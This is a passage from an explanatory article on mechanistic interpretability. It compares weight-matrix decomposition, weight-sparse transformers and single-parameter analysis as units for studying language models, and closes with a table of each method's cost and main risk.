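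Training selects pieces so that only a few matter at any position. The others must be removable in any combination without distorting the output, including combinations an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage. This prevents the method from creating a separate piece for every input, because a piece that distorts the output on other inputs would fail the test.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active pieces and used an average of 205 at each position. When they allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, so the method doesn't seem to split features as larger autoencoders tend to.

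The results also qualify the idea of a previous-token head. One head in the second layer looked like a typical example, but much of its behaviour came from a pair of pieces, one forming queries and the other keys, that spanned several heads. Ablating the query piece reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong. Ablating only the obvious head would have left part of the mechanism in place.

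The method has its own reconstruction error. The intact model's loss was 2.71. With only the pieces marked as important, its loss was 2.94 to 3.02, a level it had reached about 8% to 12% of the way through training. The pieces marked as unimportant were not always safe to remove. In a search for the most harmful combination to remove, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

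### Training a model with few weights

Another option is to train a model that is easier to divide. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, and spreading a feature over many neurons would use more of the limited nonzero weights.

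"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared sparse and dense models with the same overall loss on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. For each task, it searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

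A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the prediction held in unpruned models.

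*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post that mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size, shows why such tests are needed. Its author then pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for similar accuracy on the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and complete models. The author blames the pruning procedure, not sparse training, and notes that fixing removed nodes at zero instead of their averages may have made the circuits less faithful.

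In a network with few enough nonzero weights, even a single weight can be a unit of analysis. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each weight matters. They then ablated the weight everywhere except at the positions that fit the description, and measured how much less damage this did than ablating it everywhere. If ablating the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010 and keeping it at those positions limits the rise to 0.002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. A weight passed if keeping it only at the described positions recovered at least 75% of the effect on new text, keeping it only at the other positions recovered at most 25%, and the description covered no more than half of the text.

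In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most weights failed even in the sparse models, and the test identifies when a weight matters without showing what it computes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. These experiments are preliminary.

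### Matching the unit to the question

| Unit | Extra computation | Most useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | None | Where the model reads information from | One mechanism may extend over several heads |
| MLP neurons | None | Tracing one prediction in an existing model | Polysemantic neurons and long lists |
| Sets of heads for a concept | One forward pass per example, given a concept vector | Strengthening or weakening a behaviour | Side effects on related concepts |
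| Autoencoder features | About 12 GPU-hours per layer for a model with 2 billion parameters | Looking for features nobody has thought of | Reconstruction error and dependence on seed and size |
| Pieces of weight matrices | Training a decomposition of the whole model | Mechanisms that cut across heads | So far tested only on small models |
| Weights of a sparse model | Training a new model at 100 to 1,000 times the usual cost | Explaining a simple algorithm connection by connection | The dense model may work differently |

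For an existing large model and limited compute, neurons and heads are the best place to start, because gradient methods can rank them quickly. An autoencoder is worth training when single neurons respond to too many things to explain a behaviour, or when the aim is to discover features. Researchers should then train it with several seeds and base their conclusions on features that recur. Decomposing weights and training sparse models make more sense for studying how small networks compute, because the extra computation is manageable at that scale.
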